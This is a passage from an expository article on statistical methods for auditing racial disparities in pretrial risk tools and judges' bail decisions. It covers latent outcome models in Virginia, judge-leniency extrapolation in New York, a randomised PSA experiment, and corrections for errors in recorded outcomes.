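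Suppose the factors in the outcome equation divide defendants into low-risk and high-risk categories, but group B has a higher failure rate than group A within each category because of something the equation omits. In both groups, the tool recommends detention for 60% of those who would fail and for nobody else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants who would fail | 10% | 15% |
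| Low-risk defendants the tool recommends detaining | 6% | 9% |
| High-risk defendants who would fail | 30% | 45% |
| High-risk defendants the tool recommends detaining | 18% | 27% |

A model without race in the outcome equation can reproduce all four recommendation rates exactly. For example, its estimated failure rates could be 15% and 45% in both groups, with a sensitivity of 40% in group A and 60% in group B. An auditor would conclude that the tool misses 60% of failures in group A and 40% in group B, although it misses 40% in both. Other shared failure rates would also fit, but if there are no false positives, the estimated sensitivity for group B must be 1.5 times that for group A.

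The Virginia estimates have the same form, with a sensitivity of 49% for white defendants and 86% for Black defendants. Several omitted items could produce such a gap. A defendant charged only with misdemeanours can score at most 11 points, and 6 of those come from supervision, pending charges and previous convictions, none of which is in the outcome equation. In Rose's data, each of these three items raises the odds of recorded failure by roughly 40% to 50%, so a racial difference in them would mean some real difference in risk.

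The current charge has an even larger effect on the recommendation. The department uses a grid called the Praxis to combine the score with the type of charge. Under the 2018 manual, the grid recommends detention at 5 points for a firearm charge, 9 for a violent misdemeanour, and 11 for drunk driving or a non-violent misdemeanour. A defendant with a previous conviction, a drug history and no job has 5 points. The tool would recommend detention for this defendant on a firearm charge and release on any other charge in the study. The study's table of defendant characteristics does not show charges by race. If more Black defendants faced firearm charges, the resulting detention recommendations would appear in the model as better detection of failures among Black defendants.

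Leaving race out of the model assumes that the four listed factors capture every difference in risk between the groups. One argument for leaving it out is that race does not itself cause anyone to miss court or reoffend, but the assumption could easily be false even if that is true.

The race coefficients also depend on correct records of race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when analysts infer race from other data, errors in the inferred race turn each race coefficient into a weighted mixture of different groups' effects. Such an audit can hide a real disparity or show one that doesn't exist. Virginia's screening form has a field for race, so this is probably a smaller problem there.

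### What a detention order measures

The second proxy is the judge's decision, which the model treats as a fallible judgement about whether the defendant would fail. Judges also take other things into account. According to a 2003 report that Rose quotes, they should consider the VPRAI alongside the circumstances of the offence and the weight of the evidence. The weight of the evidence concerns whether the defendant is guilty of the current charge, not whether the defendant would come to court. Legal rules can also determine the decision. The 2009 manual mentions a "presumption of no bail" in Virginia law, under which a defendant has to give the judge a reason for release.

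Secured bonds also make the second proxy harder to interpret. The department's form lets staff record that a judge set a secured bond, which requires the defendant to provide money or property before leaving jail. Under the 2018 manual, a secured bond is consistent with a recommendation to release, even though a defendant who cannot pay stays in jail. The study's description of its data does not specify how it classified these defendants. If it counted them as detained, the second proxy partly measures wealth. If it counted them as released, some "released" defendants had no opportunity to miss court or reoffend in the community.

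Hochstedler Webb and colleagues cite research showing that members of racial minorities are given higher bond amounts and are less able to afford them. Some of the 12-point racial gap in wrongful detention could therefore come from bond amounts and poverty, even if judges assessed everyone's risk the same way. That could well be unjust, but it would need a different remedy from bias in predicting failure.

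A judge who considers only risk can still detain a defendant without predicting that the defendant will fail. Suppose a judge detains everyone with more than a 15% chance of failure, and 100 defendants each have a 20% chance. The judge detains all 100, although about 80 would not have failed. The model classifies those 80 detentions as errors, but the judge estimated the risk correctly and had a low threshold for detention.

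The tool's recommendations also reflect a threshold. The grid recommends detaining a firearm defendant at the third of six risk levels. In Rose's data, which cover all types of charge, 14.9% of supervised defendants at that level failed in any way, compared with 37.1% at the highest level. People facing firearm charges may fail more often than average, and supervision may have prevented some failures, but both rates are far below the fitted model's estimate that 98% of defendants with a "detain" recommendation would fail.

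Finally, the recommendation in the data may differ from the one the judge saw. The researchers reconstructed the tool's recommendation, but the department allows pretrial staff at each agency to override the grid in up to 15% of cases. The equations for the judge's response assume that the judge always saw the reconstructed version.

### The check against recorded outcomes

In 2025, Hochstedler Webb and Wells compared the model with recorded outcomes for those of the same 1,990 defendants whom judges had released. The 2023 paper had stated that the dataset contained no records of offences or missed court dates after the initial arrest, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 account. The 2025 paper reports three values of the AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is no better than chance.

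| Prediction | Outcome | Defendants | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk score | Supplied by the model | All | 0.838 |
| Corrected risk score | Recorded | Released | 0.668 |
| VPRAI recommendation | Recorded | Released | 0.496 |

The corrected risk score is p, the fitted probability of failure given the four risk factors. For the first AUC, the researchers replaced each defendant's unknown outcome with w, the model's probability of failure after taking race, the recommendation and the judge's decision into account. At any cut-off c, the true positive rate is then

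TPR(c) = (sum of w for defendants with p > c) / (sum of w for all defendants),

and the false positive rate uses 1 − w in place of w. This makes the test partly circular, because w depends on p. Suppose half of a group have a score of 0.1, half have a score of 0.5, and the proxies add no information, so that w = p. The AUC is then 0.74 even if the scores have no connection with anyone's behaviour. Hochstedler Webb and Wells point out that this method avoids selective labels by including everyone, but it does so by assuming that the model is right about people whose outcomes are unknown.

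The second AUC uses recorded outcomes, so it is much better evidence. The average corrected score was 19.4% for released defendants who failed and 13.4% for those who did not. This shows that the four risk factors have some value for predicting failure, but not that correcting for misclassification helped. The coefficients from the uncorrected regression of the tool's recommendation are all between 8% and 16% smaller than the corrected ones, so the two scores would rank defendants in almost the same order and should have almost the same AUC, which depends only on the ranking.

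Hochstedler Webb and Wells conclude that their model predicts failure better than the VPRAI. However, they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no recommendation, and very few released defendants had a "detain" recommendation. If 190 of the 952 released defendants failed, the recommendation's AUC could not exceed 0.59, even with no false positives. A fairer comparison would use the VPRAI's underlying score, which runs from 0 to 14.

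### The 36 people released against the recommendation

The third AUC is a serious problem for the fitted model. The published totals and uncorrected detention rates imply that judges released about 36 people despite a "detain" recommendation, 12 of them white and 24 Black. The model predicts that nearly all of them would fail, and that 21 of the other 916 released defendants would.

For a yes-or-no prediction,

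AUC = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2.

An AUC of 0.496 means that a "detain" recommendation was slightly less common among released defendants who failed than among those who did not. The table uses 190 recorded failures as an illustration.

| | Fitted model | AUC of 0.496, if 190 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 36 with a "detain" recommendation | 36 | 6 |
| Failures among the other 916 | 21 | 184 |
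| AUC of the recommendation | 0.82 | 0.496 |

If 35 of the 36 failed, the AUC could be below 0.5 only if at least 926 of the 952 released defendants failed, so the conflict does not depend on the figure of 190.

The group is small, but chance cannot explain the difference. If 6 of 36 people failed, a 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 6% to 33%. That range is compatible with a moderately useful tool, such as one whose "detain" group fails 30% of the time when others fail 20% of the time, but not with a failure rate close to 100%. Accidentally reversed coding of the recommendation would not explain the difference either, because the AUC would then be 0.504.

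Supervision after release may have prevented some failures. When a judge releases someone under supervision despite a "detain" recommendation, the grid prescribes weekly meetings, reminders of every court date and checks for new offences. But in the illustration, supervision would have had to prevent five out of six failures. Rose reports that defendants supervised under the Praxis guidelines were 1.2 times less likely to fail than those supervised without them. Supervision could have a larger effect when compared with no supervision, but preventing five in six failures would be extraordinary. If supervision did work that well, whether a defendant "would fail if released" would also have no single answer, because it would depend on the conditions of release.

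Incomplete records are another possible explanation, since some people offend without getting caught, but the records would have to miss a much larger share of failures among defendants with a "detain" recommendation than among everyone else. If all 36 failed, the records include only 6 of those failures, a sensitivity of 17%. At the same sensitivity, the 184 recorded failures among the other 916 defendants would imply about 1,100 actual failures, which is more than the number of people. The records seem more likely to be better for the "detain" group, because the strictest supervision includes regular checks of criminal records.

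Judges may also have had information that the tool lacked. Pretrial staff can report mitigating facts, and the 2018 manual gives the example of a criminal history from 20 years ago. If judges used such facts to choose whom to release, the 36 could have been unusually safe, while most of the 223 people whom judges detained as recommended would have failed. The AUC of 0.496 is therefore weak evidence against the VPRAI itself.

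This explanation does not justify the fitted model's prediction for the 36, because that prediction already accounts for their release by a judge. The model estimates judges' detention rates separately for people who would and would not fail, so it could have captured judges' private information. But its estimates for Black defendants imply that release against the recommendation is a slight sign of future failure.

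The recorded outcomes therefore contradict the model's most confident predictions. But this conclusion relies on one published AUC and on records whose origin is unclear. A table of recorded failures by recommendation, race and release conditions would allow a much better test.

### What the latent variable seems to measure

In the fitted model, 253 of the 259 defendants with a "detain" recommendation would fail, as would 102 of the 1,731 others. The latent variable is thus mostly the recommendation, plus about a hundred other defendants who tend to have similar records. This is why its coefficients resemble those for the recommendation.

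Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to test whether a measurement captures the intended construct. Predictive validity means the measurement predicts other things that should be related to the construct, and the comparison with recorded outcomes tests this. Convergent validity means the measurement agrees with other measurements of the same construct. They warn that such agreement can be falsely reassuring if nobody has validated the other measurements, as when two risk scores agree because both use arrests as a proxy for crime. Agreement between the VPRAI and the judges is similarly weak evidence, because the judges see a recommendation before they decide.

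They also treat validity as a matter of degree. The corrected risk score's AUC of 0.668 shows that the latent variable has some relationship to failure, since both depend on the same risk factors. That AUC does not justify using the latent variable to count the failures the tool misses in each racial group.

Research on label bias gives another reason for caution about leaving race out. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* studies the effect of having other characteristics in the data that reveal a person's group (the "proxies" of the title, as distinct from stand-ins for the outcome). Biased labels harmed fairness more in datasets where these characteristics were strong. Where they were weak, including in COMPAS, even the maximum level of label bias made no significant difference to the paper's fairness measure. In Virginia, Black defendants had about twice as many previous violent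 arrests on average as white defendants, so the outcome equation contains some information about race even though it omits race. How much damage this does depends on how well all four factors together predict race, which can't be determined from the published averages.

The same problem can arise when language models supply the proxies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to models that grade text, and distinguishes random measurement errors from systematic ones. If several models all grade confident writing as correct whether or not it is, a latent class model could estimate their error rates for detecting confidence, even though the latent class is labeled "correct".

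If the latent variable in Virginia represents a type of record, the sensitivities of 49% and 86% describe how often the tool would recommend detention for white and Black defendants with similar drug histories, employment, missed court dates and violent arrests. An auditor could investigate that gap without a latent variable, by adding the charge, pending cases and previous convictions to an ordinary regression of the recommendation on race. The 12-point gap for judges would be a racial difference in detention among people with similar records. That would still be important evidence of unequal treatment, but it would not show how many of those people would have appeared in court and stayed out of trouble.

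## Estimating error rates from the outcomes of released defendants

Follow-up records show which released defendants missed a court date or were arrested again, so an auditor who has them does not have to infer a latent outcome from recommendations and detention orders. In Virginia, these records contradicted the latent outcome model's most confident predictions. The records don't cover detained defendants, so the auditor must estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

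### Error rates among released defendants

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 defendants, and 400 in each group would fail if released, meaning that they would miss court or be arrested again. In each group, the audited tool flags 70% of those who would fail and 20% of the others. Judges see much the same criminal records as the tool uses. In both groups, they release 90% of unflagged people, but they release 75% of flagged people in group A and 30% in group B.

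| Among released defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number released | 840 | 660 |
| Flagged, and failed | 210 | 84 |
| Flagged, and did not fail | 90 | 36 |
| Not flagged, and failed | 108 | 108 |
| Not flagged, and did not fail | 432 | 432 |
| Failure rate | 37.9% | 29.1% |
| Apparent sensitivity of the tool | 66.0% | 43.8% |
| Apparent false positive rate of the tool | 17.2% | 7.7% |

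The tool treats the groups identically, but it looks much more lenient towards group B because judges detained most of the people it flagged in that group. The two error rates would be correct if, among people with the same true outcome, release were unrelated to the flag. That is unlikely when judges and tools use the same information.

Acting on the apparent error rates could harm the group that judges already treat more harshly. To raise group B's apparent false positive rate to 17.2%, the auditor would have to flag about 50 more people who would not fail, which would raise the group's true rate from 20% to 28%. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that tools adjusted for fairness on data from a prejudiced decision-maker can keep the same prejudices.

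*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that under certain conditions, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting data favours that group. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both effects can occur together. In the example, 29% of group B's released defendants fail, compared with 38% of group A's, so a model that used only group membership would rate group B as safer.

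One correction is to weight each released person by one over their chance of release. The 84 flagged failures in group B then count as 84/0.3, or 280, which is the true number. This works if judges' decisions depend only on characteristics in the data and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses versions of these two assumptions to get exact estimates, and gives bounds for cases where judges have information that isn't in the data.

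Both assumptions are doubtful for bail. Judges probably use private information, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* points out, and some defendants may be ineligible for release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in the missing outcomes where decision-makers consistently agree, on the grounds that their agreement reveals the likely outcome. This would be unsafe in a fairness audit, because the filled-in outcomes would reproduce any prejudice that all the judges shared.

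### Judges who differ in leniency

If courts assign cases to judges at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and differences between judges can be used to learn about the people whom stricter judges detain. *The Selective Labels Problem* used this idea in a method called contraction. The method starts with the people released by the most lenient judges, has an algorithm choose which of them to detain until it matches a stricter judge's release rate, and compares the algorithm's failures with that judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects the outcome only by changing who is released.

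Contraction counts failures only among released people, so it does not show how many detained people would have behaved well. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimates that number using prevalence, the share of all defendants who would fail if released. It estimates prevalence from judges' leniency by considering a hypothetical "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If defendants are randomly assigned to judges, the failure rate among those this judge releases would be close to the prevalence.

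No judge releases every defendant, but the auditor can extrapolate from judges with different release rates. Suppose 25% of released defendants fail under judges who release 70% of their cases, 28% under judges who release 80%, and 31% under judges who release 90%. Extending this line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated prevalence of 34%.

Once the auditor has the prevalence p, the judges' error rates follow from two observable numbers, the release rate q and the failure rate f among released defendants. Treating detention as a prediction of failure,

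false negative rate = q × f / p

false positive rate = 1 − q(1 − f) / (1 − p).

The first formula divides the number of released people who failed by the number of people who would fail if released. The second uses the number of released people who did not fail to calculate what share of all people who would not fail were detained by judges. Applying the formulas separately to each racial group allows risk to differ between groups even among people with the same four risk factors, which the Virginia model did not allow.

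### The New York estimates

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 cases heard by 268 bail judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A rotating calendar assigned judges to court shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place had little influence over who heard their case. A judge's leniency was not significantly related to defendants' characteristics taken together, although the result for Black defendants was close to the usual threshold for significance.

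The table applies the formulas to the published release and failure rates, using the prevalence estimates from the paper's preferred extrapolation.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Failure rate among those released | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated prevalence of failure | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Detained, among those who would fail | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Detained, among those who would not fail | 13.9% | 17.7% |

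Judges detain Black defendants more often than white defendants, both among those who would fail if released and among those who would not. Arnold and colleagues average these two gaps, weighting them by how many defendants would and would not fail. After they adjust for court and time, the average is 4.2 percentage points, or 62% of the 6.8-point difference in release rates. The rest reflects the estimated difference in risk. About 87% of judges had a gap in the same direction.

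They do not adjust for the charge or criminal history, because a judge who puts too much weight on previous arrests could detain more Black defendants than white defendants with the same true risk, and adjusting for arrests would hide some of that difference. When they did adjust for such characteristics, the gap shrank by 0.7 points.

The prevalence estimates depend on how the auditor extends the line. The preferred version, a local linear fit, gives more weight to judges with release rates close to 100%. In the table below, the last column is the published average gap, and the gap in wrongful detention comes from the formulas above.

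| Extrapolation | Prevalence, white | Prevalence, Black | Gap in wrongful detention (points) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Local linear | 34.6% | 43.6% | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The average gap is fairly stable, but the gap in wrongful detention doubles between the local linear fit and the straight line. An audit for equalized odds, which requires each error rate to be equal across groups, is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests.

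Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation on a quantity they already knew. They used recorded characteristics to predict failure for every defendant, then tried to recover the average prediction for all defendants from the released ones alone. The estimates were close, though the 95% interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true average. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the part of risk that recorded characteristics can predict. Judges' private information could make the real failure rates follow a different curve.

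The method also requires an exclusion restriction, meaning that the judge can affect whether someone fails only by releasing or detaining them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a defendant who pays bail has a financial reason to return to court. Two judges with the same release rate could then have different failure rates because one sets higher bail. In New York, most released defendants had no bail to pay. When Arnold and colleagues counted only release without bail as release, the gap accounted for 3.2 points of a 5.8-point difference.

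### Auditing an algorithm with the same judges

For a tool that did not make the decisions, the auditor needs another number, the share of each group whom the tool would release and who would fail. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, call this share ρ. Among each judge's released defendants, they calculate the share who failed despite a release recommendation, then extrapolate it to a release rate of 100% as before. If t is the share of the group whom the tool would release, then

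false negative rate = ρ / p

false positive rate = 1 − (t − ρ) / (1 − p).

They trained a machine learning model on released defendants in the New York data, without race as an input, and set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. The estimates of ρ were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. With the prevalences above, the model would release 65% of the white defendants who would fail and 49% of the Black defendants who would fail. Its false positive rates are much closer, at roughly 15% and 17%. The average gap is 7.9 points, nearly twice the judges' gap of 4.2 points.

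The gap in false positive rates is not statistically significant, so an auditor who cared only about wrongful detention might find no problem. The gap in false negative rates is in the same direction as in the Virginia estimates but less than half as large.

The longer working paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020), reports average gaps between 7.9 and 8.6 points across the three extrapolations. It also repeats the audit using released defendants alone, which gives a gap 1.2 points smaller. Selective labels therefore biased this comparison only slightly, unlike the one in the example with groups A and B. New York's high release rate may partly explain this, and the result might not hold where judges detain half of all defendants. Even in New York, the failure rate among released defendants understates prevalence by about 8 points for white defendants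 and 10 for Black defendants.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) trace such gaps to inputs that differ systematically between groups even among people with the same potential outcome. They use the assignment of judges to measure and remove these differences. The resulting algorithms eliminated the gap in New York. They also predicted failure more accurately, because the method corrects for the missing outcomes.

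### Bounds without extrapolation

An auditor who does not trust any of the curves can still bound the prevalence. If none of the detained defendants would have failed, prevalence is the share of all defendants who were released and failed. If all of them would have failed, it is that share plus the share detained. In New York, these bounds are 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants, and 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants.

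These ranges are wide enough to be consistent with no racial gap in judges' decisions. However, if prevalence is 34.6% for white defendants, it would have to be 51.6% for Black defendants, a difference of 17 points, for the average gap to be zero. That difference is almost twice the largest one from any of the extrapolations.

Data from more lenient judges give narrower ranges. If a judge releases 90% of defendants and 30% of those fail, prevalence must be between 27% and 37%, because only the outcomes of the remaining 10% are unknown. Using judges with a release rate of 80%, Arnold and colleagues bound the average gap between 2 and 9 points. At 90%, the bounds are 4 and 7 points. These bounds do not depend on a curve, but they require random assignment and a correct adjustment for court and time. Some judges who appear to release more than 90% may have a lower actual rate and work in courts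 with riskier defendants.

### Randomising what the judge sees

Researchers can also create the variation themselves. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that scores the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The experiment randomised whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in each case. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets defendants leave without depositing money. The true outcome is whether the defendant would fail if given a signature bond.

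Let a be the share of all defendants who receive a signature bond and fail, and b the share who receive one and do not fail. The judge's wrong decisions are the first group plus everyone who received cash bail but would not have failed:

misclassification rate = a + (1 − p − b).

The prevalence p is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same, apart from chance, with and without the recommendation. It therefore cancels when the auditor compares the two:

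change in misclassification = (a₁ − a₀) − (b₁ − b₀),

where 1 means the judge saw the recommendation and 0 means the judge did not. If a falls from 15% to 13% and b rises from 60% to 62%, the recommendation has reduced misclassification by 4 points. This calculation needs no curve and allows the judge to use private information. It does require that defendants not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since that knowledge could change their behaviour.

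Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5% of cases but did not significantly change misclassification. The judge imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, whereas the PSA recommended it in about 36%.

The PSA never decided cases alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only bound how well it would have done. In 9.4% of the cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the PSA favoured a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail. We don't know how many of these defendants would have failed on a signature bond, so the judge could have been right about all of them, some or none. As D'Amour explains, this uncertainty makes the bounds 18.8 percentage points wide when both kinds of error count equally and the auditor uses only these cases. Adding the cases where the judge saw the recommendation narrows the bounds.

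Such wide bounds can still settle the question because the opposite disagreement was more common. In 20.7% of cases, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the defendants' outcomes are known. If three quarters of these defendants did not fail, following the PSA would add a net error of about 10 percentage points, more than it could remove among the 9.4% whose outcomes are unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have misclassified significantly more defendants than the judge for missed court dates and violent crime, mainly by recommending cash bail unnecessarily. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

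With this design, an auditor could repeat the calculation for each racial group to learn whether the tool reduces the judge's errors more for one group than for another. But the auditor could not compare the judge's false positive rates between groups, because that requires each group's prevalence, which cancels out when the change is calculated and so remains unknown.

### When the recorded outcome is also wrong

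These estimates all treat the recorded outcomes of released defendants as correct. If the police miss some offences, extrapolation estimates the prevalence of recorded failure instead of true failure. Arnold and colleagues argue that police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit a new crime than white defendants who do, in which case their method overstates Black defendants' risk and understates the racial gap in judges' decisions. They found a similar gap when they counted only missed court dates, which do not depend on police detecting a crime.

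The direction of the error matters greatly. The table below applies three assumptions to the New York figures: records omit a fifth of failures in one group and none in the other, no failures are falsely recorded, and the chance of a missed failure is the same under every judge.

| | Wrongful detention, white | Wrongful detention, Black | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures missed | 13.9% | 17.7% | 4.7 |
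| A fifth of white defendants' failures missed | 9.8% | 17.7% | 7.1 |
| A fifth of Black defendants' failures missed | 13.9% | 10.7% | 0.9 |

(The average gap in the first row is 4.7 instead of 4.2 because these figures do not adjust for court and time.) The false negative rates do not change, because the missing failures reduce the top and bottom of the fraction in the same proportion. But the gap in wrongful detention reverses in the last row. An auditor cannot dismiss this possibility, because there is evidence that police were somewhat less likely to arrest Black offenders for violent crimes. Random assignment of judges solves the problem of missing outcomes but does not show whether the recorded outcomes are right.

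Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, address missing outcomes and faulty records together. They point out that a decision can change both the outcome and how accurately it is recorded. Their example, from a programme for high-risk patients, again uses medical cost as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the programme, the proxy has a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 39%. Among enrolled patients, the rates are 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. Supervision after release could similarly make police more likely to discover an offence.

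The method therefore gives the proxy a separate sensitivity, Se, and specificity, Sp, for each decision. To train a model of what would happen under one decision, such as release, it takes these steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of receiving that decision from their recorded characteristics.
2. Keep the people who received it, and give more weight to those who were unlikely to, so that the sample resembles the whole population.
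3. Replace the usual penalty for a wrong prediction with one that allows for errors in the record. If L₁ and L₀ are the penalties when the true outcome is "yes" and "no", a recorded "yes" receives the penalty [Sp × L₁ − (1 − Se) × L₀] / (Se + Sp − 1), and a recorded "no" receives [Se × L₀ − (1 − Sp) × L₁] / (Se + Sp − 1).

The new penalty, averaged over the errors in the record, equals the penalty under the true outcome. This correction applies the inversion from the Rogan-Gladen estimator to each person's contribution to training.

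If Se and Sp are unknown, Guerdan and colleagues estimate them from the lower and upper limits of the recorded rate, as in the single-proxy regressions. They assume that some people in the data have no risk of the outcome and that others are certain to have it (the "anchor assumptions"), rather than extrapolating along a logistic curve. If the overall prevalence is known, it can replace either assumption.

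Simulations with 60,000 people compared models that corrected for both problems, one of them, or neither. The table shows each model's accuracy in predicting the true outcome.

| | Record misses 40% of cases | Record is wrong 20% of the time in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54% | 55% |
| Accounts for the decision only | 51% | 75% |
| Perfect labels, but ignores the decision | 62% | 60% |
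| Both corrections, error rates estimated | 69% | 67% |
| Both corrections, error rates known | 74% | 73% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 77% | 77% |

When errors were one-sided, as with missed arrests, correcting only for the decision was no better than making no correction. The same correction worked very well when errors were equal in both directions, because such errors do not change which outcome is more likely for each person. Using estimated error rates instead of known ones lowered accuracy by 5 or 6 points in both settings.

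The anchors matter even more in real data. In tests based on Oregon's health insurance lottery, the highest estimated risk for any person was about 85%, so nobody was certain to have the outcome. An analyst who assumed that the highest-risk person was certain to have it would conclude that about 15% of cases were missed, even if the records were perfect. The method performed poorly with that anchor but well with the true prevalence and the no-risk anchor.

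Guerdan and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and the outcome, and say this is probably their most demanding assumption. It rules out the private information that the judge-based methods allow. Their main model also assumes that the proxy has the same error rates for everyone who receives a given decision, so an auditor would have to combine it with a correction that varies by group. They evaluate predictions and average effects, but do not test whether the method recovers differences in error rates between racial groups.

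### How the assumptions compare with those of latent outcome models

| | Judge assignment and released defendants' outcomes | Latent outcome models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the outcome | A recorded missed court date or arrest | The analyst's interpretation of a latent class |
| Errors in recorded outcomes | Assumed absent | Estimated, or no outcome record needed |
| Source of the prevalence estimate | Lenient judges and an extrapolation | A logistic curve, or several independent proxies |
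| Main exclusion restriction | Judges affect failure only through release | Risk factors affect the proxies only through the true outcome |
| Racial differences in risk | Estimated | Estimated with three independent proxies per group; restricted in the Virginia model |
| Data needed | Follow-up records and many randomly assigned judges | Proxies for everyone, and usually predictors of the outcome |

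Where both kinds of data exist, the judge-based method has the advantage that auditors can test more of its assumptions. They can check whether judges' caseloads look alike and how far they must extrapolate. In Virginia they would probably have to extrapolate far, because the 17 judicial officers together released only 48% of defendants. Unless a few officers were far more lenient than the rest and heard a random selection of cases, the officers' records would leave the prevalence in each racial group very uncertain.
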